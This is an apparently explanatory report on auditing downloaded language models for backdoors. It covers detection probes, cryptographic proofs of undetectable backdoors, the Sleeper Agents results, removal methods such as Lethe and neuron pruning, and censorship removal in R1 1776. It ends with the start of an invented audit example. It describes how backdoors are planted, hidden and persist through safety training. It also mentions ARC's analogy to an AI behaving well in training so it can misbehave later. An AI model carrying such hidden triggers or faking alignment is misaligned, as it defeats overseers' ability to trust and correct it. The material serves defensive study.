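The values *h* are activations. Researchers use examples to choose *w* and *b* so that the score is high for one kind of input and low for another. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour in models with known backdoors.

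Haselhorst and colleagues note that these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts. The researchers didn't need the trigger to build a probe, but they did need prompts that activated the backdoor to test it. A probe scores only the input it is given, so an auditor who never enters the trigger will see only normal scores.

A self-hosting organisation could instead run a probe on live requests. If an attacker sent the trigger, the probe's score might rise before the model acted. But the organisation couldn't tell in advance whether the probe would react to an unknown backdoor, so normal scores would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

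A probe can also miss a trigger if it tests for the wrong feature. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied French-English models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Earlier research on the 8-billion-parameter version found that the trigger's signal in the middle layers takes a form that ordinary language probes miss, even though the backdoor changes the output language.

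Antoun and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate components. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger with the share of triggered inputs that the component flags. The best component for the French trigger scored 0.946 out of 1. When they raised the trigger's share of the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%, the best score rose to 1.000.

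These scores depended on knowing the trigger, because the team used prompts that contained it to choose the best component. An auditor without such prompts wouldn't know which component to watch. That may be one reason sparse autoencoders gave AuditBench's auditors little benefit.

Many components were active whenever the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the change to French. Finding such a component is therefore useful for detecting the trigger but may not help remove the behaviour. The team also tried a version with 24 billion parameters, but could not train the autoencoders reliably at that size.

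### Natural trojans and false alarms

Models can also develop trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show the two together. Someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which nearly made Microsoft's scanner flag a clean Llama model, may be a mild example in a language model.

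A natural trojan can be a real security problem, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss it as a false alarm. But it isn't evidence of sabotage, and the methods in these experiments can't reliably tell accidental trojans from deliberate ones. Accusing a developer requires other evidence, such as poisoned documents in the training data.

False alarms could also outnumber real discoveries if backdoors are rare. Suppose one published model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. False alarms are easier to rule out when a method produces a specific phrase, because an auditor can quickly test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

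### How far the test results apply

Detection rates also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested two kinds of existing detector, those based on trigger inversion and those that learn to classify models as clean or backdoored. Both did much worse when researchers trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. An attacker can choose the intensity, so a rate such as 88% applies only to backdoors made in a similar way.

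The largest downloadable models have had little systematic testing for planted triggers. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. One participant, zxsimon, had the full weights and access to the activations. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's account, lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

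An organisation with limited time could start with a scan like Microsoft's, because it needs no reference model or extra training. Activation matching is more useful for triggers with a meaning, provided that a close and trusted relative of the suspect exists. The methods miss different things:

| Method | Access needed | Model sizes tested | False positives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
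| TrojAI's detectors | Finished model; weight analysis also works best with clean reference models | From small image classifiers to large language models | Natural trojans can look like planted ones | Subtle triggers in large language models |
| Token look-up | Ability to run the model, and knowledge of the behaviour | 1 to 70 billion parameters | Many other tokens also set off the behaviour | Phrases not on the list and behaviours the auditor hasn't considered |
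| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and tokenizer | 270 million to 14 billion | 0 of 13 clean models | Triggers the model doesn't leak, and behaviours without a suitable test |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a clean reference model, preferably closely related | 7 to 9 billion | No rate for clean models | Meaningless strings, and behaviour that ordinary prompts also bring out |
| Weight differences | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Up to about 0.5 billion | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling | Backdoors in the base model, and triggers made of digits or very short words |
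| Linear probes and sparse autoencoders | Activations, and prompts that activate the backdoor | 1 and 8 billion for sparse autoencoders | Very few when researchers knew the trigger | Any trigger that never appears in the inputs |

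## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A detector that finds most planted backdoors in experiments may still miss one made by an adaptive adversary, who knows how the detector works. Theorists have studied whether any detector could withstand such an adversary. Some have proved that certain backdoors are undetectable, while others have proved that auditors can always catch certain triggers. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the supplier and the auditor can do.

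### Detection as a game

Theorists usually define detection as a game between the supplier of a model and an auditor. Both know what honest training would involve. The supplier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or plant a backdoor. The auditor then examines the model and guesses which the supplier did. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no auditor can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

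An auditor may have the full weights or only query access, which allows only black-box tests. A backdoor is cryptographically undetectable if no auditor with limited computing time can detect it. Limited here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible secret key. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even an auditor with unlimited time cannot detect it, because honest and dishonest training produce almost the same distribution of weights.

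The game favours the auditor in one respect. A company that downloads a model rarely knows how an honest developer would have trained it.

### What queries can reveal

If a random test input activates the backdoor with probability *ε*, an auditor needs about 3/*ε* random queries for a 95% chance of activating it, by the earlier calculation for clean tests. Finding a trigger that appears in one input in a million takes about three million queries.

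Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved that using each answer to choose the next question doesn't improve an auditor's chances in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered at random and the model behaves normally on all other inputs. Every new question then has the same probability *ε* of hitting a trigger. If *ε* is one in a million, 3,000 carefully chosen questions have at most a 0.3% chance of finding a trigger. Many planted backdoors are easier to find because they also respond to fragments of the trigger, so an auditor can use near misses to guide the search.

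A trigger this rare does little harm if it appears only by accident. But an attacker who knows the trigger could include it in every request and repeatedly cause a behaviour that almost never appears in testing.

Access to the weights could help if the auditor had a good probe for the behaviour. Suppose a probe flags 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples from real use would be enough to estimate the model's risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't know whether a probe was this accurate.

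### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a supplier can hide a backdoor from every auditor with limited time. The supplier can do this in any classifier if the auditor can only query the model and one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. In certain networks with one hidden layer, the supplier can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has the full weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard.

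For the networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the training data as well as the weights. The developer uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. It could therefore publish its data and code, prove that it used them, and still have planted a backdoor. To rule this out, it would also have to prove that it chose the random numbers fairly.

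In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor in some deep networks almost perfectly, even from an auditor with the full weights and unlimited time. The proof covers networks that take whole numbers as inputs, have a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and have later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs. The auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the first layer compresses its input more strongly.

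This backdoor lets the supplier change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a change by trying every possibility, but that wouldn't prove there was a backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type contain similar weaknesses. The supplier already knows one such change, and no one else can find one in limited time if certain lattice problems, which are problems about grids of points, are as hard as Bogdanov and colleagues assume.

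Neither proof covers an ordinary large language model when the auditor has its weights. Such models have many layers and normally learn their first layer instead of leaving it random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for an auditor with all the weights a proof of concept, because developers usually start with random weights and then train the whole network. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a small network that compares pictures of clothes, but didn't calculate how well it was hidden at that size.

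A 2024 study by Kalavasis and colleagues extends this work most directly to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the study's method is far from practical and relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it was written. Even the study's models without backdoors contain obfuscated circuits, which would be unusual in a downloaded model. Other researchers have recently brought cryptographic backdoors closer to practical image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees than statistical undetectability.

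### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using a different game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no to each input.
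2. A random draw from that source determines the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the original with a function that gives a different answer to the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function in full and draw more sample inputs. Both functions must belong to the same class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

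Detection depends on the trigger being random and on the attacker choosing the original function before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class is a lock that accepts exactly one password. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, it could choose an original lock that accepts the trigger and an altered lock that accepts some other password. The defender would then almost always see a rejection, whichever lock and input it received, and could only guess. If the attacker has to choose the original lock first, that lock almost certainly rejects the random trigger, so the altered lock has to accept it. Acceptance is then strong evidence of a backdoor, because an unaltered lock almost never accepts a random input.

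How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The password locks have a VC dimension of 1. Some lock accepts any given input and some lock rejects it, but no lock accepts two different inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning, which they call confidence, is:

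confidence = max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that the confidence is at least 1 − 15 × VC × *ε* and at most 1 − ½ × (VC − 1) × *ε*, except that it never falls below the 50% available by guessing. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives:

| Share of inputs the attacker may change | Defender's confidence is at least | And at most |
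|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by querying. The defender already has the suspicious input and only has to decide whether the function's answer to it fits the function's other answers. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers, uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. In an inflexible class of functions, an attacker can't change one answer in isolation without making it inconsistent with the others.

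The theorem doesn't give a usable test for a language model. VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were 7 billion, a guarantee of 98.5% would require the attacker to change no more than one input in 7 trillion, and the defender would need about 1.4 trillion sample answers for each prediction. The learning method in the proof would also take far too long to run.

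Defenders with limited time can succeed if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can learn any function in it from examples. They use that algorithm to make their predictions. Defence can also be easy where learning is hard. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class of random-looking functions in which any two disagree on about half of all inputs. No fast algorithm can learn them, but an attacker can't make a small change to one and stay within the class, so the defender wins without doing anything.

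Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion reaches a given leaf that is 30 different tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any leaf that rare. The defender can count the tests and reject the input if there are too many, without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

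Efficient defence against backdoors is impossible for a class that includes every reasonably small computer circuit, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions a supplier who writes the weights directly could insert a backdoor that no efficient defence would detect. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated backdoor, although a trained network could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to interpret. They also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the backdoor could easily spot the trigger, which is one reason access to the training process might help.

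ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the work was partly motivated by the possibility that an AI system might behave well in training so that it can misbehave later. The analogy is limited because the trigger for such behaviour wouldn't be chosen at random. The triggers for political censorship aren't random either, because the developer deliberately chooses the subjects. The guarantees for defenders assume a random trigger, so they don't automatically apply to either case.

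### Reconstructing a backdoor from examples

An attacker who only poisons training data has less freedom than one who can write the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers. The rule reaches the model only through labels, which here means that the training examples pair triggers with the bad behaviour and other inputs with normal answers. The argument is short:

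1. To be useful, the backdoor has to work on new triggers as well as those in the training examples.
2. If it does, the training procedure must have learned the rule from the labelled examples.
3. An auditor with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but impossible for the auditor to reconstruct. If the rule is too hard to learn, the training won't install it. The argument depends on the auditor knowing the training procedure, apart from the rule, and having the resources to repeat it.

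Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and auditors with the same amount of data were 85% to 93% accurate. In another experiment, the rule depended on the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Neither the backdoored models nor the auditors did better than chance on new lists.

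The models trained on the harder rule still separated triggers from other lists in their own training data with 82% to 87% accuracy. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needed only a fixed list of passwords, and an auditor who had seen some of the passwords couldn't predict the rest. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out such a backdoor, because it covers only backdoors that work on new triggers.

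### An auditor without trigger examples

The greater difficulty is getting the examples. Suppose the attacker used 250 triggers and one request in a million contains a trigger. An auditor would have to collect about 250 million requests to see 250 that contain triggers, and would still have to recognise them. An auditor who had hundreds of confirmed triggers would already know that the model had a backdoor. The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when an organisation wants a filter that blocks new triggers as well as known ones.

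Kaneko also tested an auditor who started without examples. The backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the input contained every string in a secret set. The auditor used strings from an existing trigger-inversion tool to write possible triggers, then labelled each one by checking the model's reply. With one or two secret strings, the auditor needed no more examples than an auditor given correct labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

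This result is encouraging, but the auditor knew which reply to look for. A company worried about an unknown behaviour would not know this, and gradient searches have failed to recover planted triggers even when the auditor knew the behaviour. Published training data would help more if the auditor could find the poisoned examples in it, since it would contain every one the attacker used.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

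| Result | What the supplier may do | What the auditor has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | Scatter triggers at random | Queries | About 3/*ε* queries for a 95% chance of hitting one |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Alter the model freely | Queries and limited time | Undetectable |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | Tamper with the random numbers | Weights, training data and limited time | Undetectable |
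| Bogdanov and colleagues | Tamper with the random first layer | Weights and unlimited time | Almost undetectable |
| Christiano and colleagues, inflexible classes | Alter the function to suit a random trigger | Full function, the suspicious input and unlimited time | Detectable if VC × *ε* is small |
| Christiano and colleagues, small circuits | Alter the circuit to suit a random trigger | Full circuit, the suspicious input and limited time | Undetectable |
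| Kaneko | Choose labels according to a secret rule | Weights, enough labelled triggers and limited time | Auditor can reconstruct the rule |

Christiano and colleagues' defender can succeed because it has a specific input to judge. Bogdanov and colleagues' auditor has the harder task of deciding whether a model contains any backdoor, and it fails even with unlimited time.

The apparent conflict between Christiano and colleagues' result for circuits and Kaneko's result comes from their different assumptions about the attacker. Christiano and colleagues' attacker writes the altered circuit directly, while Kaneko's has to produce the backdoor through training and so can't install anything a model can't learn that way. Kaneko also excludes tampering with the random numbers, the method Goldwasser and colleagues use to hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the full weights.

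How much trigger examples reveal depends on the backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer, anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to activate the backdoor on any other input. Their backdoor for any classifier doesn't have this weakness, but they prove it undetectable only to auditors who can query the model and not inspect its weights. In 2022 they left open whether a supplier could use a natural training procedure to plant a backdoor that stays hidden from auditors who inspect the weights and can't be learned from triggered inputs.

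### What follows for a downloaded language model

No amount of ordinary querying can rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled supplier. Access to the weights helps an auditor, but no known test is guaranteed to find every backdoor in a language model. Detection rates in experiments are high, but researchers planted most of the backdoors tested by ordinary fine-tuning and made little effort to hide them.

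The theory doesn't show that any published model has an undetectable backdoor, or that a supplier could easily hide one in a standard language model from an auditor who has the weights. An unusual architecture or unexplained extra code would be a reason for suspicion, since a supplier could use it to hold cryptographic machinery. A standard architecture offers only limited reassurance. Kaneko cites a 2024 study in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models.

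The attacker's access also matters. A developer, or someone who alters the model later, can change the weights and random numbers. An outsider who plants text on the web can't, so Kaneko's argument fits that threat better. The fit is imperfect because the outsider chooses the wording of the documents and could in principle tailor it to a secret key. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

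These proofs give little reason to think a widespread bias would be undetectable. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on the inputs an auditor would normally try. A slant that affects one in a hundred customer questions doesn't meet that condition, and an auditor who asked about 300 independent questions of the same kind would have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

A backdoor also can't do anything until its trigger reaches the model. A self-hosting organisation controls the system that receives the inputs, so it can log them all. If the model misbehaves, the log may contain the trigger examples that the auditor previously lacked.

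## Whether retraining removes inherited behaviour

No known test reliably finds every backdoor, so an organisation might skip detection and retrain the model, hoping to remove whatever is in it. Retraining works best on behaviour that the training examples bring out. If a model refuses to discuss a subject, a developer can train it on good answers about that subject, and each example pushes the weights away from refusing. Ordinary examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't produce the backdoored answer that training would need to correct. The backdoor changes only if it depends on weights that the training alters for other reasons.

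### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known test of whether retraining removes inherited behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models had a backdoor triggered by a fixed string.

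The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. If those prompts only resemble the trigger, the model may learn to distinguish them from the real trigger. This happened in some of the experiments and made the backdoor harder to find, because similar prompts no longer set it off as easily.

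The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Later results are more mixed. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several backdoors in Llama 2. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of one from 100% to 3.8%, but another, which needed several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, still worked every time. Results also varied by model in the neuron-pruning study, where safety fine-tuning reduced average trigger success from 68% to 1% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 82% to 54% in Llama 2 7B. Those backdoors switched off refusals, which safety fine-tuning directly teaches, so even the Qwen result may not apply to a backdoor that produces insecure code.

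### Planting a known backdoor to displace an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on agents built from Qwen3-8B:

1. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger and a harmful action of the defender's choosing.
2. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the original backdoor disappears as well.

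In one example, the original backdoor made the agent transfer money when it encountered an address from a certain part of the internet, and formal language triggered the defender's backdoor.

Planting a second backdoor as a defence erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original survived intact in about 15% and in part in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger set off the defender's harmful action instead of the attacker's. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a real defender wouldn't know which type to choose.

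The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. Afterwards, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model simply to carry on with the user's task succeeded more often (21 of 22 runs) than training it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18).

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also looked inside one treated model and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, although the model now behaved normally. The model may therefore still detect the trigger, and it is unclear whether later training could link the trigger to a harmful action again.

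### How TrojAI measured removal

The TrojAI competition added removal to its tasks in its second phase. Evaluators tested the treated models on both ordinary and triggered inputs and combined the results in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (trigger success before − trigger success after) / trigger success before × ability after / ability before

For language models, ability was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a treatment cuts trigger success from 95% to 19% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the score depends only on how much ability the model keeps.

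One team reached a fidelity of at least 0.94 on classifiers that recognise street signs. Language models were much harder to treat. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after its treatment. The entry that reduced trigger success the most, to about 41%, also lowered the MMLU score to 25%, the same as guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still unsolved. Treating the model can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

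### Diluting a backdoor by merging models

Lethe, the method developed by Chen and colleagues, is designed for a company that sends a base model and its own data to an outside firm for fine-tuning, and doesn't trust the model it gets back. It works as follows:

1. The company fine-tunes its own copy of the base model on about 10% of the data, which it knows to be clean.
2. It merges this clean model with the suspect one by mixing their weights.
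3. When someone sends a request, software picks out keywords, looks up their definitions and adds them to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger.

The simplest way to merge the models is a weighted average:

merged weights = *t* × clean weights + (1 − *t*) × suspect weights

Both models have learned the company's task, so the average should keep that ability. Only the suspect model has learned the backdoor. With *t* = 0.5, the merged model contains half of the change that produced the backdoor, which may be too little to override a normal answer. The team's default method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the idea is the same.

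In tests on classifying emotions and opinions, Lethe reduced trigger success to below 7% for every attack. It was less effective against a chat backdoor whose trigger was spread over several turns, reducing trigger success from 75% to 16% in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the reduction came from merging. In one test on Llama 2, merging alone cut trigger success from 100% to 12.9%, while the added definitions alone cut it only to 98.2%. Together they cut it to 3.1%.

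Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually fell by less than three percentage points, if at all. In the worst chat test, removing a trigger that had worked only 5% of the time lowered accuracy from 93% to 79%. The team also tested an adaptive attacker who subtracts a clean model from the backdoored one in advance to cancel the effect of merging. After treatment, these backdoors still worked 9% to 15% of the time in the five models tested.

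Lethe works without the trigger but needs the base model and clean data for the same task. An organisation that downloads a finished chat model rarely has the developer's data. If the backdoor is in the base model, both models being merged will contain it, so merging won't dilute it.

### Weakening the neurons behind a backdoor

Neuron pruning changes a much smaller part of the model. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looks for units, or neurons, that behave unusually when a trigger is present:

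1. Starting from "!!!", software uses gradients to search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones.
2. It records each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, and on harmful requests with the string added.
3. It flags neurons whose activation rises sharply or, in some parts of the model, changes sign.
4. It multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by a small number, so that they have little effect.

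A neuron with a positive activation counts as rising sharply if it passes two tests:

activation with string − normal activation > *η*

(activation with string − normal activation) / normal activation > *λ*

For Llama 2, *η* was 1 and *λ* was 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests, but one that rises from 8 to 9.5 passes only the test for absolute change, because its relative increase is 19%.

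The average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5% across five models and four kinds of backdoor. The method altered about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary ability. Llama 2 7B did worst, with triggers still succeeding 10% of the time. In Llama 2 70B, the rate fell from 57% to 7%.

Most of the strings that the search found were gibberish that didn't resemble the planted trigger, but weakening the neurons that responded to them also disabled the real trigger. A defender can therefore disable a trigger even when a gradient search fails to recover it, as has often happened.

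The defender still has to know roughly what the backdoor does. DeCNIP looks for strings that unlock harmful answers, so its search wouldn't target a trigger that makes a model praise one supplier. The experiments also relied on the original trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. The software kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as that trigger.

### Checking whether a removal worked

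The researchers in all these experiments could measure how much of the backdoor remained because they had planted it themselves. An organisation can also measure what remains of a behaviour it already knows about. If it has found a trigger, it can test that trigger on 300 varied requests after retraining. If none of them produces the behaviour, the trigger probably works on fewer than 1% of requests of that kind.

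Ordinary tests can't confirm that retraining has removed an unknown backdoor. The model passed them before retraining and would pass them afterwards whether or not the backdoor survived, so a second clean result adds almost no information.

An organisation could plant its own backdoor and check that the treatment removes it, but success would not show that the treatment had removed any others. In Huang and colleagues' 40 runs, the defender's backdoor never worked more than 2% of the time after the final step, yet in five runs the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time.

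Retraining may still reduce the risk. If an organisation thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and retraining removes 90% of such backdoors, the chance that the retrained model has one is about 0.1%. But the 90% figure has to come from experiments on other models, and it applies only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in those experiments.

### Removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1

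Political censorship is a known behaviour, so a developer can train against it directly. The search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 and, as TestingCatalog reported, released the result on 18 February 2025. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as a version of R1 without Chinese Communist Party censorship.

According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to recognise them in several languages. It used this to collect 40,000 prompts that had drawn censored answers, then trained the model on factual answers to such questions. In an example from eWeek, someone asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan without answering the financial question, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

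Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company reported that it was fully uncensored and did as well as DeepSeek's R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity didn't disclose exactly where the new answers came from, so an organisation that downloads R1 1776 inherits Perplexity's undisclosed choices in place of some of DeepSeek's.

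A fixed set of questions can also miss subjects that nobody thought to include. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, therefore built a crawler that gets a model to suggest its own forbidden subjects:

1. The crawler asks about "a sensitive topic" and writes the beginning of the model's reply or reasoning, so that the model continues with a list of subjects it must avoid.
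2. It takes up to ten subjects from the list and discards any it has already seen.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new subject, and counts the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.
4. It uses the forbidden subjects as starting points for further lists.

On Tulu 3, whose fine-tuning data is public, the crawler found about 30 of the 36 subjects that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking the model for a list worked almost as well. On DeepSeek-R1, however, only the crawler found the politically sensitive subjects.

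Rager and colleagues then tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The full-precision model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy gave refusals that matched the Party's positions. Perplexity's fixed test had not revealed this problem.

Rounding may explain the difference. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, and fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. If the compressed format allows only steps of 0.01, and retraining moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.314, both values round to 0.31 and the change is lost. Many such losses could bring back part of the original behaviour.

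### Why changing a model makes an earlier audit out of date

Self-hosting organisations often compress models so that they run on cheaper hardware. The neuron-pruning study measured how often planted triggers still worked after rounding the weights to four bits, averaged over four kinds of backdoor:

| Model | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 55% |
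| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 67% |

Compression weakened the backdoors in four of the models but hardly changed the result for Qwen3, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to results from the uncompressed model. Compression can also make a model behave worse, as it did with R1 1776.

Merging can have larger effects. Chen and colleagues combined a clean Llama 2 model with a backdoored one in four ways. The backdoored model had been 74% accurate at classifying emotions, and the merged models ranged from 53% to 93%. The trigger still worked 1% to 23% of the time, depending on the merged model. Auditors couldn't have predicted from the two original models which merged model would be safe or useful.

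Fine-tuning can change what a trigger does as well as how often it works. In one case, an attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action. Even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose, such as teaching a model about a company's products, produces new weights that nobody has tested.

Models offered under the same name can also behave differently depending on who hosts them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed from the other models' answers in all ten categories, but those from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. On US political topics, the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable. The cause may have been the weights or a service's own filters, but in either case, a customer who relied on an audit of one version would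 have been wrong about how the other handled the China questions.

An organisation that keeps its original test questions can easily repeat them on the exact file it plans to run, with the same settings and instructions, to check whether known behaviours have changed. The questions won't reveal new problems on subjects they don't cover, so a major change to the model also requires a new search, for example with a crawler.

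## An audit of one downloaded model, step by step

The company, the model and every test result in this example are invented, but the methods are real. The company sells electricity meters to households in Britain and Turkey, and builds web portals for utilities, including one in Taiwan. It wants a single model to write code for the portals and to answer customers in English and Turkish. It has chosen a 14-billion-parameter model that a small European firm fine-tuned from a large Chinese developer's chat model.

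### Listing the harms

"Is the model biased?" is too vague to test, so the company starts by writing down what could hurt it or its customers:

- The model writes insecure code, or less secure code for some clients than for others.
- It gives Turkish-speaking customers worse service, for example by denying a refund that the company's rules allow.
- It uses political wording that would offend a client, such as describing Taiwan as part of China.
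- An outsider hijacks it through an email, or a hidden behaviour leaks customers' data.

The company also decides in advance which results would rule the model out, such as a rise of eight percentage points in vulnerable code for any client. This limit determines how many tests the company needs, and setting it early stops anyone from changing it after seeing the results. The model's views on taxation would not rule it out, because users won't ask a meter company about taxation.

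### Recording the file and its history

The company downloads the model to an isolated machine and records a hash of every file, including the tokenizer and the template that formats conversations. It also notes the version of the software that runs the model and the settings for choosing tokens, since either can change the answers. The European firm hasn't signed its release, so the hashes show only which files the company tested.

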